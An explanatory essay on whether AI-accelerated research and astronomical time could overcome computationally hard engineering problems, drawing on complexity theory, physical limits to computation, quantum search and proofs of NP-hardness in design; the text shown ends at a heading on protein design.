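# Can AI-accelerated research overcome computationally hard engineering problems, given astronomical time?

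## What does it mean for an engineering barrier to be computationally hard?

An engineering problem is computationally hard, or intractable, when every known method of solving it needs time or other resources that grow faster than any polynomial in the problem's size. Writers on the long-term future disagree about how far such problems will limit technology. Some expect that AI systems doing research much faster than people, and for long enough, will develop every technology that the laws of physics permit. Others reply that the laws of physics permit some machines whose designs nobody could ever find, because the search would take longer than any computer could last. The argument did not start with a single text but developed across philosophy, AI forecasting, biology and complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a problem requires.

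### The technological completion conjecture

The most exact statement of the hopeful side is the technological completion conjecture, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). According to the conjecture, if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then civilisation will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A possible technology is one consistent with physical laws and material constraints. The conjecture sets no date. It concerns capabilities, such as travel between stars, so the failure of one design does not refute it if another design gives the same capability. Bostrom also offered a weaker version, in which civilisation obtains only most of the important basic capabilities in the long run.

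Bostrom reasons that funding and attention affect which technologies come first, but not the final collection, because a neglected technology becomes easy once instruments and general understanding have improved enough, or researchers reach the same capability by an indirect route. He compares research effort to sand poured into a large but finite box. How the sand is poured determines where piles rise first, but the box eventually fills if the pouring continues.

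Bostrom points out that the conjecture could be false in two ways. Research might continue forever without people developing something they could have developed, or a possible technology might be so difficult that even an indefinitely long effort would not achieve it. A computational barrier would be an example of the second, but to make the conjecture false it would have to block every technology that could supply the capability. With endless time, energy and memory, trying every design on a finite list would succeed. The barrier exists only because physics limits how much computation anyone can do, and even a finite search may need more than will ever be available.

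*Technological completion conjecture*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, credits Bostrom with a stronger version of the conjecture, that continued research will yield all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow. The entry's edit history shows that it began with Bostrom's wording and that a later edit removed the words "important basic". This change makes the claim much easier to refute. If a lightest possible aircraft frame exists but no search can find it, the ability to build that frame is a counterexample to the wiki's version, but hardly to Bostrom's, because a slightly heavier frame also flies.

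### Three kinds of barrier

A machine may never be built because physics forbids it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, lists limits that would apply even to a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. These limits include the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase information. Bostrom's conjecture doesn't apply to machines that physics forbids, since it covers only possible technologies.

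An engineering barrier is computational when physics allows the machine and a workshop could build it from the right blueprint, but finding that blueprint among the alternatives takes more computation than anyone will ever have. Genewein and colleagues list limits from complexity theory separately from physical limits.

A third obstacle is that testing and building are slow. Researchers with a short list of candidate drugs may still need years of trials to learn which one is safe. Genewein and colleagues note that experiments no simulation can replace run in real time, and that construction takes time and energy however good the plan is.

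We can tell these barriers apart by asking what would change if researchers were given a correct blueprint. If physics forbids the machine, no such blueprint exists. If the obstacle was search, the blueprint removes it. If the obstacle was testing or building, the researchers still have to wait for the machine to be built, and they may have to run the trials anyway before they can trust the blueprint. Many projects combine search with slow tests. Drug developers, for example, look for a molecule among billions and then test it in patients. Genewein and colleagues warn that a list of general limits does not easily settle whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as "curing" ageing or simulating a whole human brain.

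### Choosing parts for a machine

A small design problem can introduce the main ideas of complexity theory. A machine has n slots, and each slot takes one part from a catalogue of three. Some pairs of parts clash. For example, a certain pump in one slot does not work with a certain valve in another. The designer has a full list of the clashes and wants to know whether any choice of parts avoids them all. The size of the problem is n, and the set of all possible choices is its search space.

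Checking one proposed design is easy. The designer looks up each of its n(n−1)/2 pairs of slots in the list. The number of lookups grows polynomially, which means it rises like a fixed power of n, in this case the square. Trying every design means going through 3ⁿ of them. The number of designs grows exponentially, which means it is multiplied by a fixed factor, in this case three, each time n rises by one.

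| Slots | Pairs to check in one design | Possible designs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 190 | about 3.5 billion |
| 40 | 780 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 100 | 4,950 | about 5 × 10⁴⁷ |

A large search space does not by itself make a problem hard. Suppose the catalogue has only two parts for each slot. A machine with 100 slots still has more than 10³⁰ possible designs, but the designer can ignore nearly all of them. She puts a part in one slot and rules out every part that clashes with it. Any slot that has lost one of its two parts must take the other, which can rule out more parts elsewhere and force further choices. If some slot loses both parts, she goes back and tries the other part in the slot where she began. If that fails too, no compatible design exists. If the forced choices end with no slot having lost both parts, the filled slots place no further restriction on the rest,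 so she never has to change them. The work grows only polynomially with n. The two-part version therefore belongs to P, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can always settle in polynomial time.

This method fails with three parts in each slot, because ruling out one part still leaves two. The designer has to guess between them, and each further guess multiplies the combinations to try. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for this version. It belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes-answers a computer can check in polynomial time, in this case by inspecting a compatible design. But failing to find a compatible design does not prove that none exists, as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains for the problem of planning a short round trip.

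The evidence that choosing parts is hard is stronger than the lack of a known method. Suppose the parts are motors that each run at one of three speeds, and two neighbouring motors clash if they run at the same speed. Choosing the motors is then the same task as colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow names map colouring as one of tens of thousands of problems that computer scientists can translate into one another, so that a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all. A fast general method for choosing parts would therefore colour every map quickly and, through these translations, quickly solve every problem in NP. A problem with this property is NP-hard. An NP-hard problem that is itself in NP, like the parts problem, is NP-complete.

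Whether fast methods for these problems exist is the question of whether P equals NP. According to Aaronson (2017), in *P ?= NP*, the mathematician John Nash nearly formulated this question in a 1955 letter to the US National Security Agency. It is still open, but most specialists expect the answer to be no. In Computational Complexity, Fortnow firmly holds that view and doubts that a person or a machine will prove it in his lifetime. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, was 96% confident that P and NP differ. That leaves a small chance that a polynomial method for choosing parts exists but nobody has found it.

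"Hard" here means worse than polynomial, which is a weaker condition than exponential, and events in 2026 made the difference important. The standard test case is 3-SAT, the problem of setting n true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions on at most three variables each. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, held that every method needs exponential time in the worst case, meaning that for some fixed ε greater than zero, no method always finishes within about 2^(εn) steps. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) describes the algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic that refuted it. Their running time is 2 raised to an exponent that grows like n·log log n/√(log n). This exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but the running time is still far above any polynomial.

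### From a hard problem to a hard barrier

Growth rates describe what happens as n increases without end, so they can be a very poor guide for an engineer with one machine to design. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of the new type, applied to general 3-SAT through one of the published constructions, gain nothing below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The observable universe has roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. In Computational Complexity, Fortnow allows for a mismatch between theory and practice in either direction. P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, or P and NP might differ while existing software handles the cases people care about well.

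Existing software can cope because NP-hardness concerns the worst case, meaning the computation needed for the most difficult input of a given size. The average case, the typical computation needed for inputs drawn from some distribution, can be far easier. When few parts clash, almost any order of choosing leads to a working machine. When nearly all of them clash, a search reaches a contradiction after a few choices and can stop. The hard cases tend to lie between these extremes, and a designer may never meet one. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow notes that good tools now solve or closely approximate many practical instances of NP-complete problems. He treats a proof of NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches, whereas textbooks once treated it as a reason to give up. Many such tools are heuristics, methods that often work well but don't guarantee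 finding the best answer or finishing quickly. Genewein and colleagues likewise caution that the complexity limits on their own list are often worst-case bounds, and that approximate solutions often need far less computation in practice.

How hard a problem is also depends on how good the answer has to be. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of places is NP-hard in general. On 18 March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. According to Eurasia Review, researchers had shown by June that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was within 0.01 percent of the shortest possible length. Proving that it was the shortest took until May 2004, and the full computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer. A delivery firm would not have needed the proof, because the route found more than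 a year earlier was already good enough.

NP-hardness of the general problem is therefore weak evidence that a given technology is out of reach. For hardness to block the technology, the specific instance engineers face must be large, its clashes must have no regularity that a search could use, and a near miss must be worthless. A machine that fails completely when one part is wrong comes closer to meeting these conditions than one that only becomes less efficient. Engineers can also often change the problem by redesigning the machine so that fewer of its parts interact.

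### A century of research in a decade

Accelerated research is research by AI systems that make as much progress in a calendar year as human researchers would make in many. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) made the best-known attempt to quantify it in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They think advanced AI will more likely than not bring about a century of technological progress, at the average pace of the last hundred years, in less than a decade.

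MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the growth of human and AI research effort. Human effort rises by about 4% a year. When they wrote, the cost of running an AI model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the stock of computers for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold each year. This growth hardly affects total research effort while AI contributes little of it. Once AI effort matches human effort, which they expect within two decades and perhaps within one, the total begins to grow at roughly the AI rate.

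MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for two kinds of diminishing returns to research effort. Each advance takes more work as a field discovers more, which they call "fishing out", and researchers who work in parallel duplicate and obstruct one another's work, which they call "stepping on toes". In the usual economic model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to S^λ·A^(−β), where S is research effort and A is the level of technology. A positive β represents fishing out, and a λ below one represents stepping on toes. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade requires total effort to rise at least 600-fold over that decade, or to roughly double every year. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If effort grows 4% a year, it rises about fiftyfold in a century. Making the same advances ten times as fast takes at least ten times as much effort at every stage,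 for a total rise of about 500-fold.

Their conservative scenario easily meets this requirement. Even if training runs stop growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement, they project that research effort will rise about ten-million-fold in the decade after parity, enough for more than three hundred years of progress. To allow for experiments and equipment that thinking cannot replace, they raise the requirement to a 10,000-fold increase, which the conservative scenario still exceeds by a factor of a thousand. This allowance is an assumption and the least supported number in the argument. The growth rates are better supported because Genewein and colleagues, using later data, put growth in effective computing power at about tenfold a year and call that a low estimate.

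The estimate is weaker evidence about hard problems than its size suggests, because it is an average over all fields. A civilisation could make a century of progress every decade and still lack one particular machine. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a century of progress could come from mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy subjects even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. In their model, research becomes steadily more difficult, but no single technology requires 10⁴⁷ trials.

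### Faster computers and better methods

Accelerated research can speed up a hard search by running a known method faster or by discovering a better one, with very different effects. If the designer of the machine with three possible parts per slot tries every combination, a computer a thousand times faster can handle about six more slots in the same time, since 3⁶ is 729. Genewein and colleagues argue that brute-force search fails in virtually every realistic domain, including chess, even with more computing power, and that advances in AI have come from searching more efficiently.

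A better method for the parts problem randomly removes one of the three catalogue parts for each slot, then applies the fast two-part method to what remains. If a compatible design exists, each of its parts survives with probability 2/3, so the whole design survives with probability (2/3)ⁿ. On average, about 1.5ⁿ repetitions are enough to find a working machine. With 100 slots and a billion attempts a second, the random method would take about 13 years, compared with about 10³¹ years for trying every combination.

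That improvement came from a short argument about probabilities, and no plausible gain in hardware matches it. But the number of attempts still grows exponentially, and with 300 slots the random method needs about 7 × 10⁵² of them. Further research might lower the base of the exponential again, or find regularities in the machines engineers actually want to build. If P and NP differ, no research by people or AI will produce a polynomial-time method that works for every list of clashes.

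### Three lengths of time

Astronomical time can mean anything from a few thousand years to the lifetime of stars, and three spans cover the range. Thousands of years covers the period since farming began, which Bostrom dates to about 10,000 years ago. A million years is half the time since *Homo habilis* appeared and several times the age of our species. Ten billion years is more than twice the age of the Earth and nearly three quarters of the age of the universe. Proposals such as self-replicating space probes usually involve spans of millions of years or more.

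If AI kept producing a century of progress per decade, a thousand of these calendar years would contain ten thousand years of research at today's pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for roughly one decade of this acceleration and expect the feedback that drives AI progress to level off eventually. Waiting ten billion years instead of a thousand multiplies the available time by ten million. Research effort grows by the same factor during the decade of their conservative scenario.

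## How far can speed and astronomical time extend a search?

### What a speed-up buys

If an engineer has n yes-or-no design choices to settle and can only try every combination, the search takes up to 2ⁿ steps. A computer that can perform B steps before the deadline can therefore handle up to log₂ B choices. Each extra choice doubles the number of combinations, so making the computer S times faster adds only log₂ S choices. A million is about 2²⁰ and a billion is about 2³⁰, so if the limit was 50 choices, a million-fold speed-up raises it to about 70 and a billion-fold speed-up raises it to about 80.

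The same hardware extends a search much further if the search takes n³ steps. The largest solvable size is then the cube root of B, so a million-fold speed-up multiplies it by 100, for example from 1,000 parts to 100,000.

Extra time and extra processors have the same effect as extra speed. As Aaronson points out in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, anything that 10²⁰ processors can do in time T, one processor can do in 10²⁰ × T. Using that many processors lets a search settle 66 more choices. Running the search for ten billion years instead of one adds 33. The ten-million-fold growth in research effort that MacAskill and Moorhouse project for a single decade would add 23, if all the effort went into trying combinations. A civilisation with all three advantages, a combined factor of 10³⁷, could settle about 123 more choices.

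When a search takes exponential time, its work grows by a fixed factor b each time the problem size n rises by one. Running it S times faster adds log S / log b to the largest n it can solve in a given time. A million-fold speed-up therefore adds about 13 when b is 3, 20 when b is 2 and 145 when b is 1.1.

### Heat, energy and the speed of a computer

Physics limits how large S can become. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. The basic laws of motion never merge two different states into one, so resetting a memory cell to 0 must leave some trace of its old value elsewhere, usually in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding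 the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, round it up to 3.2 × 10⁻²¹ and note that an average modern computer uses millions of times more. With a fixed supply of energy, a million-fold improvement in efficiency would add 20 choices to a 2ⁿ search.

Landauer's bound applies only to steps that lose information. A logic gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 loses none, since the output reveals the input. A gate that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1 loses information, because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM showed that a computer can do any computation in reversible steps. The computer keeps every intermediate result, copies out the answer and then runs backwards to its starting state. In principle, such a computer could search without using Landauer's minimum energy at each step, but in practice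 it makes occasional errors, and correcting them means erasing bits.

Reversible computers still have a maximum speed. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd uses a theorem of quantum mechanics by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, which implies that a system with average energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer counts as usable energy, E = mc² is about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and the maximum is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Splitting the energy among more processors slows each one in proportion, so the total stays the same.

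This machine is unlikely ever to be built. Lloyd calculates that its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would require a power flow of about 4 × 10²⁶ watts through a one-litre box, slightly more than the Sun's total output. For a kilogram of ordinary matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus, he estimates about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Computing at the absolute limit instead would let a 2ⁿ search cover 36 more binary choices in the same time.

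### The whole universe as a computer

In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applies the same theorem to all the matter within the cosmic horizon, the region from which signals could have reached us since the Big Bang. For density ρ and age t, the energy in this region is roughly ρc² × c³t³. Dividing by ħ gives operations per second, and multiplying by t gives about ρc⁵t⁴/ħ operations in total. Lloyd estimates this total at 10¹²⁰ operations, on at most 10⁹⁰ bits stored in matter.

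Lloyd's inputs, a density of 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre and an age of ten billion years, give about 2 × 10¹¹⁹ operations. He also derives a simpler formula, (t/t_P)², where t_P is the Planck time of 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. This formula assumes that the universe has the critical density, which separates eventual collapse from endless expansion, and gives about 3 × 10¹²¹. Lloyd deliberately ignores small constants, and the larger result allows only seven more choices in a 2ⁿ search. His round figure of 10¹²⁰ is close to 2⁴⁰⁰.

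Lloyd's total covers only the past. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman calculate a total for the future by a different method and get almost the same number. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so distant matter eventually recedes too fast for anyone to reach it. They imagine machines that spread outwards at nearly the speed of light, convert matter into radiation and beam it back to their starting point. Matter more than halfway to the horizon is too far away for its energy to arrive, and the expansion weakens the beams that do arrive. The energy collected is 1/64 of the energy inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

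An accelerating universe also has a lowest natural temperature, because its horizon gives off faint radiation at around 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. Dividing the collected energy by the Landauer limit, the minimum energy per bit, at that temperature gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits processed over the entire future. Computing power that doubles every 18 months would reach this total after 400 doublings, so Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years.

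Krauss and Starkman's limit assumes that dark energy, which drives the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density and that processing each bit uses the Landauer minimum energy. A reversible computer would avoid most of that energy use, so 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ is better read as a limit on erasures than on all operations. They also considered a network of computers that process matter where they find it and send home only the answers. Using the Margolus–Levitin speed limit instead of Landauer's bound, they found that such a network would process about a sixth as much, because each computer eventually loses contact with home.

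### Three budgets

The table below gives the largest n that a search could reach under three budgets. The budget for today's largest computers is an estimate based on a cluster of a million chips, each performing 10¹⁵ steps a second, or about 3 × 10²⁸ steps in a year. If that estimate is too low by a factor of a thousand, the values of n in the last column rise by 10.

The number of operations available to one star system comes from Scharf and Witkowski's calculation for a structure that captures the Sun's entire output and computes at 290 kelvin, roughly room temperature. At the Landauer limit, it performs about 10⁴⁷ irreversible bit operations a second, or 3 × 10⁶³ in a billion years. Dividing the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts by the Landauer energy per bit gives the same rate to within a factor of two. The table counts each operation as one step of the search, which overstates how far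 the search can go because testing a design takes many operations.

| Budget | Steps | Largest n if cost is n³ | Largest n if cost is 1.1ⁿ | Largest n if cost is 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's largest computers for a year | 3 × 10²⁸ | 3 billion | 688 | 95 |
| One star system for a billion years | 3 × 10⁶³ | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1,534 | 211 |
| Lloyd's whole universe | 10¹²⁰ | 10⁴⁰ | 2,899 | 399 |

The last row has more than 10⁹¹ times as many steps as the first, yet the largest solvable n is only about 4.2 times as large for both exponential methods. Lowering the base from 2 to 1.1 multiplies n by 7.3 for any number of steps. An engineer with today's computers and a 1.1ⁿ method can therefore solve larger problems than someone using Lloyd's whole universe as a computer with a 2ⁿ method. The engineer keeps this advantage as long as the base is below about 1.18. Lowering the base requires a better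 algorithm, because no amount of hardware changes it.

Better engineering around the star would change the middle row only slightly. Robert Bradbury proposed "Matrioshka brains", nested shells in which each outer layer computes with the waste heat of the layer inside it. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright, 2023) finds that nesting shells gives little or no advantage for computation. In the ideal case, the amount of computation depends on the temperature at which starlight arrives and the temperature at which heat finally leaves, and one shell can use the whole difference.

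A colder shell computes more per joule. At 29 kelvin, the Sun's output could power ten times as many erasures, enough to search three more choices, but the shell's radius would have to be a hundred times as large, about 180 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Wright concludes that, for a given amount of material, very small, hot shells are generally best. Reversible computing could raise the total amount of computation much further. If the Sun's entire mass computed at Lloyd's maximum speed for a billion years, a 2ⁿ search would reach 324 choices instead of 211.

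The star's budget is still large enough to solve some problems that are hopeless today, but doubling the size of the machine can exhaust it. For a machine with 300 slots and three possible parts for each, the random method based on the fast two-part version needs about 7 × 10⁵² attempts. At a million steps per attempt, the assumed cluster would take about 2 × 10³⁰ years and the computer around the star about 20,000 years. With 600 slots, the method needs about 5 × 10¹⁰⁵ attempts, far beyond the star's budget.

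Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives an extreme example in which an exponential algorithm taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be much faster in practice than a polynomial one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The assumed cluster could run the exponential algorithm up to an n of more than six billion. Even at n = 2, the polynomial algorithm would need about 10³⁰¹⁰ steps, more than Lloyd's universe could perform. Aaronson defends the distinction between polynomial and exponential algorithms because polynomial ones have usually turned out to be efficient in practice and exponential ones inefficient.

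### Quantum search

The state of a quantum computer with n quantum bits is described by 2ⁿ numbers, called amplitudes. Measuring the computer gives only one design, with a probability that depends on that design's amplitude. Unless the program has first concentrated the amplitude on a correct design, the measurement is no better than a random guess. It is therefore misleading to say, as popular accounts often do, that a quantum computer can try all 2ⁿ designs at once.

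In 1994 Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved that a quantum computer searching N unordered items for one marked item must look at the list at least about √N times. Their proof first runs the program on a list with no marked item and finds the item that the program examines with the least total probability. Marking that item changes the computation too little to detect unless the program looks at the list about √N times. Soon afterwards Lov Grover found a method that reaches this limit.

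The limit for a quantum search of 2ⁿ designs is 2^(n/2) steps, so a given number of steps can handle twice the n. If quantum steps take no longer than ordinary ones, the last column of the table becomes 189, 422 and 797. This raises n much more than a million-fold speed-up would, but the number of steps still grows exponentially with n.

The proof covers only programs that test candidates without using the problem's structure. Quantum computers can do better when they can use that structure. For example, Peter Shor's algorithm factors whole numbers in polynomial time, although nobody has shown that factoring is NP-complete. Nobody knows whether a quantum computer could use the structure of NP-complete problems to solve them in polynomial time.

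Aaronson discusses one serious attempt, the quantum adiabatic algorithm. It starts a physical system in a lowest-energy state that is easy to prepare, then slowly changes the forces on the system until its lowest-energy state encodes the answer. If the change is slow enough, the system stays in the lowest-energy state. Early simulations by Edward Farhi and colleagues suggested that polynomial time would be enough, but the simulated problems had no more than about 20 variables. Wim van Dam, Michele Mosca and Vazirani later constructed 3-SAT problems for which the standard version of the algorithm takes exponential time. In these problems, most routes lead to a false optimum that satisfies nearly all the conditions.

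### Waiting for a colder universe

Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, falls as the temperature drops, so a civilisation might get more computation from the same energy by waiting for the universe to cool. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggest in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) that this could explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations. According to their aestivation hypothesis, named after the sleep of some animals through hot summers, advanced civilisations have gathered their resources and gone dormant.

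The cosmic background radiation is now about 3 kelvin and cools as the universe expands. After about 1.4 trillion years it will be colder than the radiation from the cosmic horizon, and waiting longer will bring no further cooling. By then the temperature will have dropped by a factor of about 10³⁰, so a joule will be able to erase up to 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. Sandberg and colleagues note that, on this calculation, the mass-energy of the Earth alone could power more computation in that era than the whole observable universe could today.

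Sandberg and colleagues also calculate what a civilisation could do with the ordinary matter of a supercluster of galaxies. If it must finish within 10³³ years, before protons may decay, its own waste heat keeps it at 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ kelvin. The paper gives a total of 10⁸⁰ erasures for this case, but its figures for power, duration and temperature imply about 10⁹⁰. A civilisation that takes longer and runs at 10⁻⁸ kelvin could perform 10⁹³. Near the lowest possible temperature the total is 10¹¹⁵, but the civilisation must wait about 10¹⁷ years after each erasure for the heat to escape.

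Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the reason for waiting. Erasing bits produces entropy, or disorder, and the original proposal treats the background radiation as the only place to put it. They argue that the present universe has many other places, because most of its matter is far from equilibrium. Heat flowing from a hot body to a cold one can drive an engine that erases bits and deposits their entropy in the cold body, until the two reach the same temperature.

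The total number of erasures depends on how far the bodies were from equilibrium at the start, not on the temperature of the background radiation. One bit of "negentropy", the gap between a system's actual entropy and the most it could hold, is enough to erase one bit of error at any date. A civilisation that computes in this way today therefore loses nothing by not waiting. Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting helps only after a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has brought it to a single temperature.

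Once that has happened, their model matches the original proposal, and the number of further erasures grows in inverse proportion to the final background temperature. The objection is therefore mainly about when to compute, and a large bonus at the very end remains possible. The objection is convincing on timing because it relies only on standard thermodynamics and the fact that stars are hotter than their surroundings. The size of the final bonus is less certain. Bennett and colleagues warn that their model treats the background radiation as an infinite heat reservoir, and that a finite one could invalidate both their argument and the original.

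The dispute matters little for a 2ⁿ search, because even the full factor of 10³⁰ adds only about 100 choices and requires waiting a hundred times the present age of the universe. If the search grows as 1.1ⁿ, the same factor adds about 725 choices.

### The NP Hardness Assumption

All of these limits apply to methods and machines that people already understand. Aaronson proposes a more general principle, the NP Hardness Assumption, that nothing in the physical world can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. It implies that P and NP differ but is stronger, because it also covers quantum computers and any other physically possible device.

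Aaronson states a version of the assumption with specific numbers instead of growth rates. It concerns whether a network of 10⁸ points, some of them joined by lines, contains a clique of 10⁷ points, meaning a group in which every point is joined to every other. The assumption is that no physical procedure can decide this in general, with at least a 2/3 probability of being right, within 10⁸⁰ seconds as experienced by the person waiting. That is more than 10⁶² times the present age of the universe. The number of groups to check has about 14 million digits, so a computer checking them one by one would not finish in that time even at 10¹²⁰ steps per second.

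Choosing compatible parts for a machine is the same kind of problem. We can draw a point for each possible part in each slot, and a line between two points if they belong to different slots and the parts do not clash. A working design for n slots is then a clique of n points.

The concrete version is in one respect a bolder claim than the general one, because even an exponential algorithm could refute it. An algorithm that took 1.000001ⁿ steps would need only about 3 × 10⁴³ steps at n = 10⁸, which the computer around the star could perform in a fraction of a second. Aaronson accepts this and says that the finite statements are what matter. The subexponential 3-SAT algorithms of 2026 do not come close to refuting his example, because their estimated advantage on general 3-SAT begins only at astronomically larger sizes.

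Aaronson's evidence comes from proposals that seem workable but fail. Amplitudes in a quantum computer can change only linearly, which prevents one correct answer from quickly dominating the others, even though the computer seems to try every answer at once. Relativity would let a user leave a computer running on Earth, travel at nearly the speed of light and return after little time has passed on board. But gaining exponentially more computing time requires coming exponentially close to the speed of light, which takes exponentially more fuel. A computer that halved the duration of each successive step would reach the Planck time, below which present theories of space and time break down, in fewer than 150 steps. Aaronson also considers soap films and other physical systems that seem to settle into optimal arrangements, and finds no reason to think they avoid the computational difficulty.

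These failures are suggestive but not conclusive. The quantum result applies only to searches that ignore a problem's structure, and nobody has proved that P and NP differ. Aaronson compares the assumption to the principle that no signal can travel faster than light, which physicists trust more each time an ingenious proposed counterexample fails.

Aaronson also thinks the NP Hardness Assumption would be useful to physicists because it rules things out, such as time travel into the past. Suppose a computer receives a candidate design from its own future. If the design works, the computer sends the same design back in time. Otherwise, it sends back the next design on a list of candidates. If a working design exists, the only consistent history is one in which the computer receives a working design from the start, even though nobody searched for it. Aaronson presents the assumption as a computational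 version of physicist David Deutsch's principle that knowledge needs a causal process to bring it into existence.

Some critics say that growth rates have no bearing on a finite universe. Aaronson replies with the clique example, and adds that mathematicians can sometimes prove limits for a fixed problem size. For example, Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer found a problem in logic for which any circuit that solves all cases of size 610 needs at least 10¹²⁵ gates, more than the number of operations in Lloyd's universe.

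Other critics doubt that a law of physics could be merely a claim that something takes a very long time. Aaronson answers that the second law of thermodynamics is already such a claim. The gas in a box will eventually gather on one side by chance, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of particles. He concedes that his assumption, unlike the second law, could be refuted by mathematics alone, through a proof that P equals NP. He therefore suggests separating the mathematical conjecture from the physical claim that no mechanism exponentially speeds up a search that ignores structure.

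The objection Aaronson finds most interesting is that drawing the line at NP-complete problems is arbitrary. Physicists could just as well have assumed that factoring is intractable, and they would then have ruled out quantum computers. He replies that a fast method for NP-complete problems would have much greater consequences than fast factoring. It would quickly find the smallest circuit that reproduces any given body of data, such as stock prices or the human genome, and he thinks that anyone who can compress data this way can largely understand and predict it. This argument is about how surprising such a power would be, and it is weaker than the evidence from failed proposals.

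The assumption also has limited relevance to engineering because it concerns the worst case among all networks of 10⁸ points, and an engineer's particular network may be much easier.

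## Which engineering problems have been proved hard, and what do the proofs show?

Several engineering tasks, such as choosing the subsystems of a machine or the amino acids of a protein, are NP-hard in their general form. An NP-hardness proof blocks a technology only if the cases engineers face are hard, those cases are too large for any available computer, only the optimum or an answer just as hard to find will do, and no other design provides the same capability. NP-hardness also rules out a fast algorithm for the general problem only if P and NP differ, which has not been proved.

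### Choosing subsystems and laying out circuits

In engineering, synthesis is the step from a list of required functions to a description of a machine that provides them. Maimon and Braha (1996), in *On the complexity of the design synthesis problem*, built a formal model of design and proved that a special case of synthesis, the Basic Synthesis Problem, is NP-complete. *Design-as-satisfiability* (2002) describes computer synthesis as a search for a sequence of production rules, or design steps, that ends in a structure meeting all the requirements. Even a design that is merely good enough is hard to find in general.

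The proof concerns a general model of artifacts, and engineers can choose to build simpler ones. Maimon and Braha conclude that restricting an artifact's structure can make synthesis tractable. Engineers already restrict it this way when they use standard modules with fixed connections. The theorem rules out a fast method that works for every synthesis problem, but it does not identify any particular machine that engineers want and cannot design.

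*System design is an NP-complete problem* concerns a more concrete task, in which an engineer selects subsystems from an allowed set, matches their interfaces and tests the result against performance and cost goals. The proof translates the Knapsack Problem into this task. In Knapsack, each item has a weight and a value, and the question is whether some selection reaches a target value without exceeding a weight limit.

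Knapsack is hard only when the numbers are enormous. A standard method fills in a table with a row for each item and a column for each possible total cost. For 1,000 subsystems and a budget of a billion dollars, counted in whole dollars, the table has 10¹² entries, which a modern chip can fill in quickly. The method fails when costs and values have so many digits that the table is too large to fill in, but engineers never know costs that precisely. Matching the interfaces may also be hard, as it was for the machine with clashing parts.

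The same paper gives this hardness as the main reason engineers do not try to produce optimal systems. Braha and Maimon (1998), in *A Mathematical Theory of Design*, also regard most design optimisation as intractable, but they give other reasons for accepting a satisfactory design. Designers often do not know all the alternatives and may have no way to rank one requirement against another, and more computing power would not solve either problem.

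Circuit design shows how little a hardness theorem can matter in practice. In *The Complexity of Design Automation Problems*, Sahni, Bhatt and Raghavan review the problems that software must solve to design circuits and show that most are NP-hard. They also consider it unlikely that any fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within a fixed percentage of the optimum. Engineers nevertheless design chips with billions of transistors. They don't need the exact optimum, because a chip still works if its wires are somewhat longer than necessary.

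### Choosing the amino acids of a protein

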